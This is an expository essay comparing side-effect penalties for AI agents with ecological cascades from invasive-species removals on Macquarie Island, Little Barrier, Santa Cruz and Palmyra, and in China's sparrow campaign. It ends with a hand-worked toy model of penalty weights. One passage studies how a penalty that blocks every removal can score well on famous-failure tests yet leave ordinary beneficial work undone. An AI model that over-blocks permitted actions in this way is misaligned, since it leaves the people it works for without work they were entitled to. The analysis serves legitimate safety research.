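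In sample runs of 70 steps, the calibrated agent did less harm than AUP in summer (61 against 88) but more in winter (55 against 19). The paper defends the winter result as the right trade-off because the agent explored far more of the grid while fewer animals were about. Over both runs, however, the calibrated agent did slightly more harm in total (116 against 107). Its rule lowers the penalty weight whenever harm falls below the target rate, which lets harm rise back toward that rate even in a season when the agent could easily do less.

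## What happened when cats were removed from Macquarie Island?

Unlike the eight species in the calibrated agent's gridworld, the species on Macquarie Island affected one another. Cats ate rabbits and seabirds, rabbits ate the plants that shelter seabird nests, and brown skuas, large predatory seabirds native to the island, ate rabbits. The island is 34 km long and 5 km wide and lies about halfway between Tasmania and Antarctica. Sealers reached it in 1810. They introduced cats within the decade, rats and mice by accident, and rabbits for food in the 1870s. Managers have since targeted the rabbits, then the cats, and then the rabbits, rats and mice together.

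### Rabbits, from 1978

By the 1950s botanists were warning that rabbits were destroying the island's vegetation. Poisoned oats had little effect. In 1966 managers first tried Myxoma virus, which causes the rabbit disease myxomatosis, but it didn't spread, probably because the island had no insect to carry it between rabbits. They then introduced the European rabbit flea, spent ten years distributing it, and released a different strain of the virus in 1978.

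This time it worked. Terauds, Doube and colleagues (2014), in *Using long-term population trends of an invasive herbivore to quantify the impact*, estimate that the rabbit population fell from over 350,000 in the late 1970s to under 30,000 through the 1980s and early 1990s. The vegetation grew back. Older estimates put the peak much lower, at 130,000 to 150,000. Terauds and colleagues found about 2.3 times as many rabbits with a thermal camera as observers with binoculars found on the same plots, so rabbit numbers from different studies of the island are hard to compare.

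Cats were already a serious threat to burrowing seabirds before rabbits became scarce. An estimate from the early 1970s, when rabbits were plentiful, put the number of seabirds killed by cats at about 60,000 a year. *Methodology and challenges of a complex multi-species eradication in the sub-Antarctic* (Springer, 2016) dates the first cat control to 1975, three years before the virus took hold. The usual account is that cats turned to seabirds when they ran short of rabbits. *While the cat's away*, an innovations-report press text about the best-known study of the island, gives this as the reason for a cat eradication programme that began in 1985. The dates only partly fit that account, although the shortage of rabbits may have made things worse for the seabirds.

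### Cats, to 2000

The managers wanted to stop burrowing petrels from dying out on the island. Petrels come ashore only to breed, mostly at night, and nest in tunnels, which protects them from predatory birds but not from cats. In the 1970s, cats ate an estimated 11,000 white-headed petrels a year, and only 15% of that species' nests produced a fledgling, according to The Conversation's *Ridding Macquarie Island of pests pays off as seabirds come back*. Trapping intensified in the late 1990s, and the Tasmania Parks and Wildlife Service removed the last cat in 2000.

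The campaign succeeded by its own standard, and some birds responded almost at once. In May 2000, researchers confirmed that grey petrels were breeding on the island after an absence of more than 80 years. Blue petrels and fairy prions began to return from the offshore rock stacks where they had survived.

Meanwhile, rabbit numbers had started to rise in the late 1990s, and Terauds and colleagues estimate that they peaked at about 221,000 in 2005. The monitoring understated the early part of this increase. Staff had counted rabbits on the same eight plots since 1974, but those plots poorly represented the coastal slopes and terraces where the increase was concentrated. Seven more plots, mostly near the coast, were added only in 2005.

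The rabbits ate tall tussock grass and large-leaved herbs down to short lawns or bare ground. By 2007, nearly 40% of the island's area had changed, almost 20% of it moderately to severely. The loss of plant cover made the steep slopes more prone to erosion and landslips.

The rabbits affected albatrosses, which cats had apparently left mostly alone. Cleeland, Pardo and colleagues (2020), in *Introduced species and extreme weather as key drivers of reproductive output*, followed marked birds of three species for 20 years. At the height of the rabbits' effect, the modelled probability that an adult would breed had fallen by 35% in black-browed albatrosses, 50% in grey-headed albatrosses and 26% in light-mantled albatrosses. In the first two species, the fall came four and a half years after the island-wide peak in rabbits. Both nest in the south, where rabbit numbers peaked later. Breeding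 recovered as the rabbits disappeared, which supports the link between rabbits and breeding, but the evidence is a correlation over time on one island.

### Did the rabbits increase because the cats were gone?

Bergstrom, Lucieer and colleagues (2009), in *Indirect effects of invasive species removal devastate World Heritage Island*, argued that cats had been keeping rabbit numbers down. Rabbit numbers rose substantially after the cats were eradicated, even though staff were still releasing the myxoma virus. They also calculated from the cats' diet that the cats could have eaten between 4,000 and 13,700 rabbits, which was most or all of the population by the estimates they used.

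Dowding, Murphy and colleagues disputed this within months in *Cats, rabbits, Myxoma virus, and vegetation on Macquarie Island*. The group included Springer, who later managed the rabbit eradication. They accepted that the loss of the cats might have contributed but thought three other changes had also contributed.

They suspected that rabbit numbers rose mainly because the virus was controlling them less. From early 1999 to late 2000, managers could get no new stock. The laboratory made its last batch in October 2000, with an expiry date of April 2002, and staff used it over smaller and smaller areas until it ran out in 2006. Blood samples from 2004 also showed that many living rabbits carried antibodies, so they had been exposed to the virus and had not died of it, at least not yet. Springer later called this resistance, but the original critique described the samples only as consistent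 with a virus losing its effect.

The second change was that rabbits had more food, because edible plants had covered the island during two decades with few rabbits. The third was that autumns were warmer than average in four of the six years after 2001, which may have helped young rabbits survive.

The island's history also supports Dowding and colleagues. Cats had lived there for about 60 years when rabbits arrived, yet the rabbits established themselves and multiplied. They were abundant again in the 1970s, while cats were still present. The diet calculation also ignored breeding. At the rate recorded in 1974–75, 2,000 female rabbits would produce almost 40,000 young a year, far more than the cats could have eaten.

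The statistics were open to a similar objection. The original models recorded the virus only as present or absent, so a year with a few expired vials counted the same as a year with a full programme. When the models covered 1974 to 2006, the virus and rainfall predicted rabbit numbers best. Cats became a significant predictor only in a second set of models, which covered only the years after the virus arrived and treated it as constant.

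Bergstrom and colleagues replied in *Management implications of the Macquarie Island trophic cascade revisited* that the early history proved little, because seabirds were then so plentiful that cats did not need to live on rabbits. By 1997 the seabirds had largely gone and rabbits were the only major item in the cats' diet, so cats could have been limiting rabbit numbers in the 1990s even if they had not done so in the 1870s.

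They also ran new models that included the number of virus releases each year. Staff released the virus by shooting rabbits with air-gun pellets soaked in it, and the Parks and Wildlife Service had records of the hits. The models covered 1991 to 2006 and treated the virus as almost absent from 2003, after the last batch had expired. The absence of cats was still significant. Bergstrom and colleagues attributed about 20,000 extra rabbits to it using the lower population estimates and about 40,000 using the higher ones. On the models' logarithmic scale, that is roughly 46% or 77% more rabbits than there would have been with cats.

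In the first model, the coefficient for the virus, 0.00034, is for one hit, so a fall of 1,000 hits a year would add 0.34 to the logarithm of rabbit numbers. That is about twice the 0.165 that the same model assigns to the loss of the cats, so their description of the virus's effect as small is misleading. In the model with the higher population estimates, the coefficient for the virus was slightly larger but not statistically significant. The models also had little data to separate the two causes, because the virus was effective in only about two of the years without cats.

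The two causes may not be separable even in principle. Myxomatosis blinds rabbits, which makes them easier for cats to catch, so cats may have killed rabbits that would otherwise have recovered. Dowding and colleagues also suggested that the virus may have reduced rabbit numbers enough for cats to keep them low. In that case, the cats did control the rabbits, but only while the virus was working. Research elsewhere in Australia has found that predators can hold down a rabbit population only when it is already sparse, but nobody has the data to test whether this happened on Macquarie Island.

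Later accounts mostly attribute the surge in rabbits to several causes. The Threatened Species Recovery Hub (2017), an Australian research programme that studied the island's recovery, names the loss of the cats, a less effective virus and the regrown vegetation. That seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence. Removing the cats probably increased the number of rabbits, but the estimate of 20,000 to 40,000 is much less certain than its small p-values make it look, and the surge might have been far smaller if the supply of the virus had continued.

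### Had anyone foreseen it, and what did it cost?

The 1996 plan for removing the cats mentioned that rabbits might increase, budgeted for the virus and included rabbit control in the campaign. Dowding and colleagues cite the plan to dispute the description of the damage as unintended. They say nobody had anticipated the scale of the increase because nobody knew when the work began that the virus would become unavailable.

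Bergstrom and colleagues replied that the warning took up a single sentence in a plan that dealt mainly with what would happen to the remaining seabirds if rabbit control continued without cat control. They had called the cascade predictable themselves, but complained that managers had not expected its extent. If managers had, they might have put far more effort into other control methods as soon as they learned that virus production would stop, and funding might have come sooner. The two sides agree on most of the facts. The managers had identified the risk and had a safeguard against it, but they had no adequate replacement when it failed.

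Bergstrom and colleagues wrote that further conservation action would cost more than AU$24 million. This figure is a poor measure of the harm from removing the cats, although many readers took it as the price of doing so. The harm was about a decade of grazing, erosion and lost albatross breeding. Dowding and colleagues pointed out that managers had planned since 1991 to control or eradicate the rabbits, rats and mice once suitable methods existed. Most of the cost was for bait, transport and delivery, and would have been much the same with cats on the island and fewer rabbits. The reply to Dowding and colleagues did not address this point.

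Bergstrom and colleagues had also suggested that one larger campaign might have worked better than several small ones. That option didn't exist in the 1990s. Even when planning for the rodents began in 2004, the largest island that had been cleared of ship rats was about 1,000 hectares, and Macquarie is 12,785. Waiting until all the pests could be removed at once would have left the cats preying on petrels for another decade.

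### Rabbits, rats and mice, to 2014

The Tasmanian and Australian governments committed AU$24.7 million in 2007 to remove the three remaining species. Helicopters began dropping cereal pellets laced with the poison brodifacoum in June 2010, but bad weather ended the work after they had covered about 8% of the island. Scavenging birds had eaten poisoned carcasses, and staff found 960 dead birds. The federal environment department ordered a review, which concluded that abandoning the project would do more harm to the island than continuing.

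Before trying again, managers released a different virus, rabbit haemorrhagic disease virus, in February 2011. It killed an estimated 80–90% of the rabbits and left carcasses that were safe for birds to eat. By the time baiting resumed in May, most of those carcasses were gone, and far fewer rabbits remained to take the poison. Staff found 1,464 dead birds that year, after helicopters baited the whole island twice. Per hectare baited, this was about an eighth of the 2010 figure.

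Hunters with dogs then killed 13 more rabbits, including a litter of four. Search teams covered more than 92,000 km on foot before the Parks and Wildlife Service declared success in 2014.

Brown skuas still suffered badly. The poison killed more than 500 of them, according to the Threatened Species Recovery Hub's *How the brown-skua, a top-native predator, is responding to rabbit eradication* (2021), and the survivors had lost one of their main foods. Travers, Lea and colleagues (2020), in *Bottom-up effect of eradications*, used ten years of breeding surveys and found that nests fell from 7.14 per square kilometre before the eradication to 3.73 in the first three years after it. Breeding success fell from about one chick per nest to as low as 0.38. Whether the loss of prey or the poison did more to reduce breeding varied by area. Only the loss of prey is an ecological cascade. The poisoning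 resulted from the eradication method, and a different method might have avoided it.

Managers had expected skua numbers to fall, but nobody had estimated by how much, as the University of Tasmania's marine institute, IMAS, acknowledged in *Research reveals flow-on effect of invasive mammal eradication on remote Macquarie Island*. One reason may be that people wrongly assumed rabbits kept the skua population artificially high, so that some decline would only return it to its natural level. But cats and rats had destroyed most of the petrels that skuas would once have eaten, so the rabbits had probably replaced that food rather than added to it. When the rabbits disappeared, the petrels could not recover fast enough to fill the gap.

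Another concern was that hungry skuas would switch to eating threatened petrels. Most switched to penguins instead, and pairs nesting near penguin colonies now raise more chicks than pairs farther away. The researchers don't expect the skuas to reduce penguin numbers, since there are more than 1.5 million breeding royal penguins alone.

### The island since the eradications

Skua nest density recovered to a peak of 75% of its earlier level five years after the eradication. Breeding success showed little sign of recovery in the seven years that Travers and colleagues tracked it.

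The petrels are doing better. White-headed petrels number about 12,800 pairs, and their breeding success has risen from 15% to about 80%. Antarctic prions, the most common of the four species in a survey published in 2024, number about 160,000 pairs. In 1999 an estimated 500 to 600 pairs of blue petrels nested on offshore stacks, and researchers also found burrows on the main island. By 2018 there were about 5,588 pairs, according to Hindustan Times' *In 2000, cats were eradicated from Macquarie Island*. Rats attacked some of the first nests back on the main island, so part of this recovery probably depended on the later campaign. Grey petrels are still in the low hundreds, and all four species occupy only a tiny fraction of the island. Nobody surveyed the island before the sealers came, so researchers infer what a full recovery would look like from similar islands with different histories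 of invasion.

*Macquarie Island* (2025), a World Heritage assessment by the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), reports that most of the island's vegetation is in its best condition for more than a century. The exception is the Macquarie cushion plant, which dominates the high, windswept ground. In the worst areas, up to 90% of the cushions have died. A drier, windier climate started the dieback, and a disease now appears to be driving it. The result may be a regime shift in which grass and bare ground replace the cushions. Forecasters expected introduced starlings and redpolls (small finches) to increase once the rabbits and rodents were gone, but no one monitors these birds, and funding for the existing monitoring is uncertain.

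On October 17, 2026, Australia confirmed the island's first cases of H5N1 bird flu, in an elephant seal and a kelp gull (Reuters, *Australia confirms first H5N1 bird flu case on sub-Antarctic Macquarie Island*). The government had announced in August that it would withdraw staff from the research station because of the risk of an outbreak. According to the IUCN assessment a year earlier, brown skuas might carry the virus, and their new feeding habits could help spread disease between penguin colonies.

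## How often does managing one species harm others, and by what routes?

On Macquarie Island, removing the cats probably helped rabbits strip the slopes of vegetation, and removing the rabbits then left skuas short of food. Elsewhere, managers have harmed other species through prey that they added, smaller predators, shared predators, plants and insects. Ecologists and economists have studied at least one case of each in some detail, but it is much harder to establish how often such harm happens.

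### A smaller predator: rats on Little Barrier Island

Little Barrier Island, or Te Hauturu-o-Toi, lies off northern New Zealand. Pacific rats reached it early in Māori settlement, and cats arrived around 1867. Both ate Cook's petrel, a burrowing seabird. Managers removed the cats between 1977 and 1980, partly to protect the petrels.

Reuters' *Knocking out top predator may not save prey* reports a study by the biologist Matt Rayner and colleagues, which found that the petrels bred less successfully after the cats were gone. With both cats and rats on the island, 32% of breeding burrows produced a fledged chick. Without the cats, only 9% did. The figure rose to 59% after managers eradicated the rats in 2004.

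The researchers think that cats had kept rat numbers down and that without them more rats preyed on the nests, an effect called mesopredator release. The recovery after 2004 is good evidence for this. *Cook's petrel (Pterodroma cookii)* (Imber, West and Cooper, 2003) provides more, reporting a similar improvement on another island, Whenua Hou, after rats were eradicated there. But at lower altitudes on Little Barrier, breeding changed little even when the rats disappeared, perhaps because rats there had plenty of other food.

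These figures describe nests. Cook's petrels live for up to 30 years and breed slowly, so a count of adult birds might not have revealed a problem until years after most nests began to fail. The figures leave out the adults that cats killed.

Adult deaths mattered a great deal for the black petrel, another burrowing species on the island. Griffiths, Bell and colleagues (2019), in *Costs and benefits for biodiversity following rat and cat eradication*, report that in the 1970s cats killed up to 28% of the adults at the colony and up to 67% of the fledglings that emerged from burrows. There were then 50 to 100 breeding pairs, and there may now be as many as 600. Removing the cats probably saved the black petrel from dying out on the island, though it set back another petrel's breeding for more than two decades.

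The rats may have harmed other species too. Skink numbers appeared to fall between the two eradications, and the number caught in traps rose 18-fold after the second. Griffiths and colleagues think mesopredator release may also explain this pattern, but nobody monitored most of the other species that rats eat.

### A shared predator: pigs, eagles and foxes on Santa Cruz Island

In the 1990s golden eagles colonised Santa Cruz Island, off California, where feral pigs gave them a steady supply of piglets. The eagles also ate island foxes, which almost died out. Collins, Latta and Roemer (2009), in *Does the Order of Invasive Species Removal Matter?*, note that as few as seven eagles could have caused the decline. Ecologists call this *apparent competition*, in which one prey species harms another by supporting a predator that eats both.

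The pigs had attracted the eagles, but a mathematical model of the three species showed that if the pigs were removed first, the eagles could turn to the remaining foxes and hasten their extinction. Eagles were hard to catch, but managers never carried out a proposal to kill the last of them because it was so contentious. They trapped eagles instead, removing 44 between 1999 and 2006, and left the pigs until the end of that period. They then killed 5,036 pigs in about 15 months.

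One pair of eagles avoided capture and nested again after the pigs had gone. Collins and colleagues compared the prey remains in the pair's nests from before and after the pig eradication. By weight, foxes rose from 17.5% of the prey to 51.5%, and native birds rose from 3.4% to 48.5%. The later nest held the remains of 13 foxes, equal to about 5% of the estimated 264 foxes on the island that year.

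A single nest is weak evidence. The pair might have eaten more foxes because rival eagles had gone, or because there were more foxes to eat. Collins and colleagues consider these explanations less likely. Both nests were in the same canyon, and although fox numbers had nearly doubled since 2001, pigs had been about 20 times as abundant as foxes before the pigs disappeared. The nest also matches the model's prediction.

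Managers avoided the worst outcome here because they had a forecast and acted on it. A target of zero pigs would have given them no reason to deal with the golden eagles first. They also released 61 bald eagles on the island, which some people hoped would keep golden eagles away. This release may have harmed foxes, since evidence from neighbouring Santa Rosa Island suggests that bald eagles may also kill them.

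### A released plant: coconut palms on Palmyra

Black rats probably reached Palmyra, a small atoll in the central Pacific, during the Second World War. Managers eradicated them with poison bait in 2011. Wolf, Young and colleagues counted seedlings on 55 strips of forest, once in 2007 and four times after the eradication (*Invasive rat eradication strongly impacts plant recruitment on a tropical atoll*, 2018). In 2007 they found no seedlings of *Pisonia grandis*, a native tree in which many seabirds nest. One month after the eradication, they found an average of 12.5 per strip.

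The rats had also been eating coconuts and the growing tips of young coconut palms. People brought these palms to Palmyra, probably within the past 1,500 years. The palms often form stands with few other trees and compete with *Pisonia* for water. Coconut seedlings remained scarce for the first year after the eradication, so a study that ended in 2012 would have missed their later increase. By 2016 there were 13 times as many seedlings as before the eradication.

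Wolf and colleagues also report more seedlings for five of the six native tree species they studied, although the increase was statistically clear for only three. They expect the eradication to benefit native species in the long run and suggest that managers may have to control the palms. Many seedlings never reach the canopy, so five years of counts aren't enough to determine which trees will make up the future forest.

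Researchers looked for this kind of problem before a planned eradication of mice on Sand Island, part of Midway Atoll, where the mice had begun to eat nesting albatrosses. Holthuijzen, Flint and colleagues (2023), in *An invasive appetite*, analysed droppings and hair from 318 mice and found that most of the plants and arthropods they ate were not native. Some of these species might spread once the mice are gone, but a diet study can't show whether mice were limiting their numbers.

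Removing a predator can also harm the herbivore a manager wants to protect, through its food supply. Haller‐Bull and Bode (2021), in *Modeling herbivore functional responses causing boom‐bust dynamics following predator removal*, simulated 1,000 randomly generated communities, each with vegetation, a native herbivore and an introduced predator. In some of them, removing the predator quickly let the herbivore multiply until it ran short of food and crashed below its original number. The herbivore could later recover, but one bad fire might have wiped it out while its numbers were low. This may have happened to the woylie, a small Australian marsupial, during a fox-baiting programme, though other explanations have been proposed.

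### Released pests: China's sparrow campaign

In 1958 the Chinese government set out to eliminate four pests: rats, flies, mosquitoes and sparrows. Sparrows were on the list because they eat grain. But they also feed their young insects, which can make up 70–80% of a fledgling's diet. People destroyed nests, shot birds with slingshots and banged pots to keep them in the air until they dropped from exhaustion. They killed roughly two billion sparrows in two years.

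Frank, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Campaigning for Extinction*, estimated how the sparrow campaign affected harvests and people. They had no county-level sparrow counts from before the campaign, so they used a habitat model to score how well each county suited the birds. They then compared changes in crop yields across counties with different scores. Before the campaign, the score was unrelated to yields. Afterwards, a county that scored one standard deviation higher had 5.3% lower rice yields and 8.7% lower wheat yields than it would otherwise have had.

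Sweet potatoes, which grow underground and are less exposed to locusts and planthoppers, did better in the counties that suited sparrows. This fits the idea that insects caused the losses, although farmers had also switched to sweet potatoes because the state did not requisition them. Direct evidence of insect outbreaks is mostly anecdotal.

Frank and colleagues attribute 19.6% of the national fall in crop yields during the Great Famine of 1959–61, and nearly two million deaths, to the killing of sparrows. A 2026 VoxDev summary of the research puts the deaths at more than two million, or about 6% of the famine's total. Estimates of that total range from 16.5 million to 45 million, so two million deaths could be from 4% to 12% of it.

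Ecology and government policy both contributed to the deaths. The government expected the campaign to raise harvests, and it demanded more grain from the counties where harvests were falling most. The campaign also coincided with the Great Leap Forward, which disrupted farming in many other ways. Frank and colleagues controlled for several of these, including steel production, livestock and grain quotas. Their estimate would still be wrong if counties that suited sparrows suffered more from a policy they did not control for.

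Scientists had warned of the danger. The biologist Zhu Xi pointed to Frederick the Great, who tried to eliminate sparrows in Prussia in 1744 and later had to import them after pest outbreaks. In 1960 the Chinese government replaced sparrows with bedbugs on its list of pests and reportedly imported 250,000 sparrows from the Soviet Union. Rice and wheat yields gradually recovered.

### Added prey: shrimp in Flathead Lake

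Managers can also start a cascade by adding a species. In the twentieth century they introduced *Mysis*, a small freshwater shrimp, to lakes in western North America as food for salmon and trout. The shrimp spread downstream from stocked lakes into Flathead Lake, Montana, where researchers first detected them in 1982. Their density peaked in 1986, about when the lake's kokanee salmon fishery collapsed.

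The *Mysis* shrimp competed with the fish they were meant to feed, because both eat zooplankton, the tiny animals that drift in the water. The shrimp stay deep during the day and come up at night, so fish that hunt by sight near the surface catch few of them. In Flathead Lake, smaller zooplankton replaced large water fleas, and grazing on algae then declined. The effects reached the connected river and the land around it.

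*A lack of genetic diversity and minimal adaptive evolutionary divergence* (2024) describes long-term declines of several fish species in multiple lakes after the introduction of *Mysis* shrimp, which makes coincidence a less likely explanation than it would be for a single lake. Crews are removing the shrimp from some waters, but nobody has found a practical way to eliminate them. China could stop killing sparrows and import more, but the managers of these lakes have no comparable remedy.

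### How common is the harm?

Ballari, Kuebbing and Nuñez (2016), in *Potential problems of removing one invasive species at a time*, looked for a general answer in experiments and field studies. They screened 403 articles for research that measured how native species fared with two invasive vertebrates present and with only one. Eight studies qualified, and together they contained 128 separate observations. Ballari and colleagues expressed each result as Hedges' $d$:

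$$d = J\,\frac{\bar{x}_{\text{one}} - \bar{x}_{\text{two}}}{s}$$

Here $\bar{x}_{\text{one}}$ and $\bar{x}_{\text{two}}$ are a native species' average performance, such as growth or survival, with one and with two invaders. The pooled standard deviation $s$ puts different kinds of measurement on the same scale, and $J$ corrects for small samples. A negative $d$ means the native species did worse with one invader than with two.

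Every group of observations had a negative or neutral average. The average $d$ was −0.13 where the missing invader was a carnivore (106 observations), −0.25 for mammals, and −0.06 for herbivores, which is too close to zero to distinguish from no effect. The negative averages probably arise because invaders often hold each other back, by competition or predation, so the one that remains does more damage.

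An effect of −0.13 is small. If the results follow a bell curve, the average native group with one invader did worse than about 55% of the groups with two. The sample is also narrow. Fish account for 93 of the observations and pairs of carnivores for 106, and only 19 come from islands. Most of the data concerns animals such as competing salmon, cichlids and tadpoles, whose interactions may differ greatly from those of cats and rats on a seabird island. Ballari and colleagues found no average benefit from removing one invader, but they say it probably helps native species in some situations.

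The comparison is also between two invaders and one, so it doesn't apply to an island with a single invader or to a programme that eventually removes them all. On Little Barrier, the results of a study ending in 2003 would have matched the meta-analysis, but by 2005 Cook's petrels were breeding better than at any time in the record.

Broader accounts of island eradications are much more favourable. Griffiths and colleagues report more than 1,000 successful eradications of invasive vertebrates worldwide, and cite a 2016 review by Jones and colleagues for the many documented benefits. *Cat Gets Its Tern*, a case study of cat predation on a threatened seabird, reports that removing cats from islands has reduced seabird deaths and let seabirds return to former colonies, although surging rat numbers have slowed the recovery in some cases.

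Leaving invasive mammals in place also endangers native species. *Past and estimated future impact of invasive alien mammals* (2016) analysed the loss of threatened vertebrates from islands around the world. Of the 12 groups of invasive mammals it considered, rats, cats, pigs, and mustelids and mongooses accounted for most of the variation in these losses. The study also predicted how much eradications would reduce the extinction risk of individual species.

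More recent evidence supports this. On Lord Howe Island, off Australia, the breeding success of black-winged petrels rose from as low as 2.5% in 2017, when rats were present, to 67% in 2020, after their eradication. In New Zealand, some people feared that eradicating rats from the island of Taukihepa would harm other birds by helping weka, large flightless rails that eat eggs and chicks. Weka did become much more common after managers eradicated the rats in 2006. Carpenter, Fletcher and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of a native avian predator (weka; Gallirallus australis) and colony density*, followed 126 sooty shearwater nests at sites with and without weka and estimated that weka made almost no difference to breeding success, although the estimate is very uncertain.

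Lasting harm to native species therefore seems to be the exception among island eradications, but nobody has a reliable figure for how often it happens. The count of more than 1,000 successes includes any eradication that removed the target species, even if another species declined unnoticed. Wolf and colleagues found few detailed studies of how plant communities change after rat eradications, though managers have attempted more than 650 of these eradications. All the studies that looked at seedlings came from temperate New Zealand. If coconut palms have surged on other atolls, there may be no earlier count to reveal the change.

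### Why the famous failures are a biased sample

A cascade becomes well known only if it is large, somebody was measuring the right species, and the result was surprising enough to publish. Researchers are less likely to study an eradication that went as planned, and later authors have less reason to cite it. The same examples also recur. Ballari and colleagues cite Macquarie Island, as do Collins and colleagues, and Haller-Bull and Bode open with the petrels of Little Barrier.

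Ballari and colleagues checked for publication bias by plotting effect sizes against sample sizes, and found the pattern they would expect if there were none. With only eight studies, the check is weak at detecting missing results from research that was carried out, and it can't detect eradications that nobody studied.

The bias can also run the other way, because published successes are no more a random sample than published disasters. Griffiths and colleagues conclude that conservationists must tell more success stories to ease public concern about eradications, and their lead author works for Island Conservation, which helps carry out eradications. That does not make their data wrong, and they also report disappointments. Several forest birds on Little Barrier, including the tūī and the hihi, were less common in recent counts than in earlier ones, and forest birds have not generally increased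 as managers had predicted.

The main problem with testing side-effect penalties only on famous failures is that this can't reveal false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that managers plan 100 removals and five would seriously harm other species. A penalty blocks four of those five and 38 of the 95 harmless ones. It would score 80% on a test of the five harmful removals, even though 38 of the 42 removals it blocks are harmless. A penalty that blocked every removal would get a perfect score on the same test. But it would harm species like the black petrel, because cats would have gone on killing its adults and chicks.

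The famous cases also involved large harms, so a designer who sets the penalty weight $\beta$ high enough to stop something like the sparrow campaign learns little about whether it would prevent an ordinary, modest harm. Hindsight makes the test easier too. Ecologists now know that rats were the species to watch on Little Barrier, so anyone reconstructing that decision will include rats in the model. The planners on Sand Island, by contrast, have a long list of plants and arthropods and don't yet know which, if any, will matter.

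A fairer test would include removals that went well and feared cascades that never appeared, such as the weka on Taukihepa. It would also have to set in advance how long to follow each case and which species to count, because the cat eradication on Little Barrier looks like a failure if judged by Cook's petrels in 2003 and a success if judged by black petrels today. Ideally, the cases would be drawn at random from a register of eradications, but most would then lack the data needed to score them. Even on Little Barrier, one of the better-studied islands, nobody monitored the two native bat species before, during or after either eradication.

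## Would the penalties have stopped the removal of the cats?

A four-state toy model, worked out by hand, gives a partial answer. The numbers that follow come from this analysis, not from experiments. RR and AUP can each stop an agent from removing the cats where removal would destroy the vegetation, and allow removal where it would not, but only if the designer picks the penalty weight from a fairly narrow range. If the agent could later restore the vegetation, RR treats the two cases alike.

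### Four states and two worlds

The island either has cats or doesn't, and its vegetation is either intact or bare. It starts with cats and intact vegetation. At each step the agent can do nothing, remove the cats, damage the vegetation or restore it. It can't bring the cats back. The agent gets a one-time task reward of 1 for removing them.

In the *benign world*, the agent can damage and restore the vegetation whether or not there are cats. In the *cascade world*, it can do so only while the cats are there. One step after they are gone, the vegetation turns bare and the agent cannot restore it.

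The cascade world is an extreme version of what Bergstrom and colleagues proposed for Macquarie Island. It doesn't include the rabbits, though they are the unstated reason why the vegetation collapses. The collapse also has a single cause, whereas Cleeland and colleagues attribute the real surge in rabbits to several.

The agent knows which world it is in and discounts the future at 0.9 per step. With the stepwise inaction baseline, the penalty for removing the cats compares the island just after the removal with the island after one step of doing nothing, where the cats and vegetation are still present.

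### Relative reachability

The undiscounted version of RR asks only whether the agent could ever get to each state, so every entry is 1 or 0:

| State | From the baseline | After removal, benign world | After removal, cascade world | Cascade world, one step later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats, intact vegetation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cats, bare vegetation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No cats, intact vegetation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
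| No cats, bare vegetation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Without rollouts, the penalty uses only the state right after the removal. In both worlds the agent can no longer reach the two states with cats but can still reach the two without them, so RR is 2/4, or 0.5. In one world the vegetation is about to collapse, but it is still intact at that moment, and the agent's current state counts as reachable.

An inaction rollout adds the later steps. With a discount of 0.9, the method of Krakovna and colleagues gives the first state in the rollout a weight of 0.1 and all the later ones together a weight of 0.9. Nothing changes in the benign world, so RR stays at 0.5. In the cascade world, the state with no cats and intact vegetation is reachable for the first step only, which is a loss of 0.9:

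$$d_{RR} = \frac{1 + 1 + 0.9 + 0}{4} = 0.725$$

The collapse therefore adds 0.225 to the penalty in the cascade world. The other 0.5, more than two-thirds of the total, comes from the absence of cats, which is what the designer asked for.

### Attainable utility preservation

For AUP, the designer has to choose auxiliary rewards. Suppose there are four, which pay 1 for every step with cats present, cats gone, vegetation intact or vegetation bare. Multiplying each total by one minus the discount puts it on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means the agent collects the reward at every step from now on. The values are:

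| Auxiliary reward | From the baseline | After removal, benign world | After removal, cascade world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats present | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cats gone | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Vegetation intact | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Vegetation bare | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The entries of 0.9 are for goals that the agent could reach in one step, so it misses only the first reward. The 0.1 is for vegetation that lasts one step and then disappears. The differences from the baseline average 0.275 in the benign world (1, 0.1, 0 and 0) and 0.5 in the cascade world (1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0).

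Even without rollouts, AUP gives different penalties here in the benign and cascade worlds, which RR did not. This is because an auxiliary reward for intact vegetation adds up over every future step, while undiscounted reachability only requires the agent to be in the state once. Adding rollouts to AUP leaves the benign penalty at 0.275 and raises the cascade penalty to 0.545.

These figures use the version of AUP that Krakovna and colleagues tested, which compares the values of states. The original formula from Turner and colleagues compares the values of actions and divides by SCALE, the agent's total prospects if it does nothing. The results are almost the same, 0.27 and 0.50. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) also uses the stepwise baseline but averages only the losses, so the gain on the "cats gone" reward isn't counted and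 the figures are 0.25 and 0.475.

If the designer had thought only about cats and supplied just the first two rewards, the AUP penalty would be 1.1/2, or 0.55, in both worlds, so no choice of weight could distinguish them. Random auxiliary rewards would do better, because about half of them would rate a catless island with vegetation above a bare one. This would work only because the states already include the vegetation.

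In this model, the collapse adds exactly 0.225 to both AUP and RR. AUP separates the worlds more clearly than RR because the intended removal adds only 0.275 to AUP, compared with 0.5 to RR.

Neither penalty depends on whether the change is bad. Suppose the island starts bare, and removing the cats makes the vegetation grow back for good, so that the agent can no longer strip it. This is the cascade world with the labels "intact" and "bare" swapped, so RR is again 0.725 and AUP is again 0.5. Lindner and colleagues describe the same problem in a chemical plant, where penalizing the mass of waste may lead the agent to choose a reaction that produces a small amount of mostly toxic waste over one that produces more waste, all of it harmless.

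### How narrow is the useful range?

The agent removes the cats if the task reward of 1 exceeds $\beta$ times the penalty. With RR and rollouts, it removes them in the benign world if $\beta$ is below 2 (1/0.5), and in the cascade world if $\beta$ is below about 1.38 (1/0.725). Only a value of $\beta$ between 1.38 and 2 allows the harmless removal and stops the harmful one. For AUP with four rewards, this range is 2 to 3.64.

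Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) warn in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* that a designer could miss such a range with the obvious search method, which is to start with a weight so high that the agent does nothing and then lower it gradually. The designer might take a million steps through weights that stop the agent from acting, they write, and then reach a dangerous one on the next step. In the toy model, a designer who starts at 100 and keeps dividing by ten goes from 10, where the agent leaves the cats alone in both worlds, to 1, where it removes them in both. A designer who keeps halving reaches a weight that works, 1.56, only by luck.

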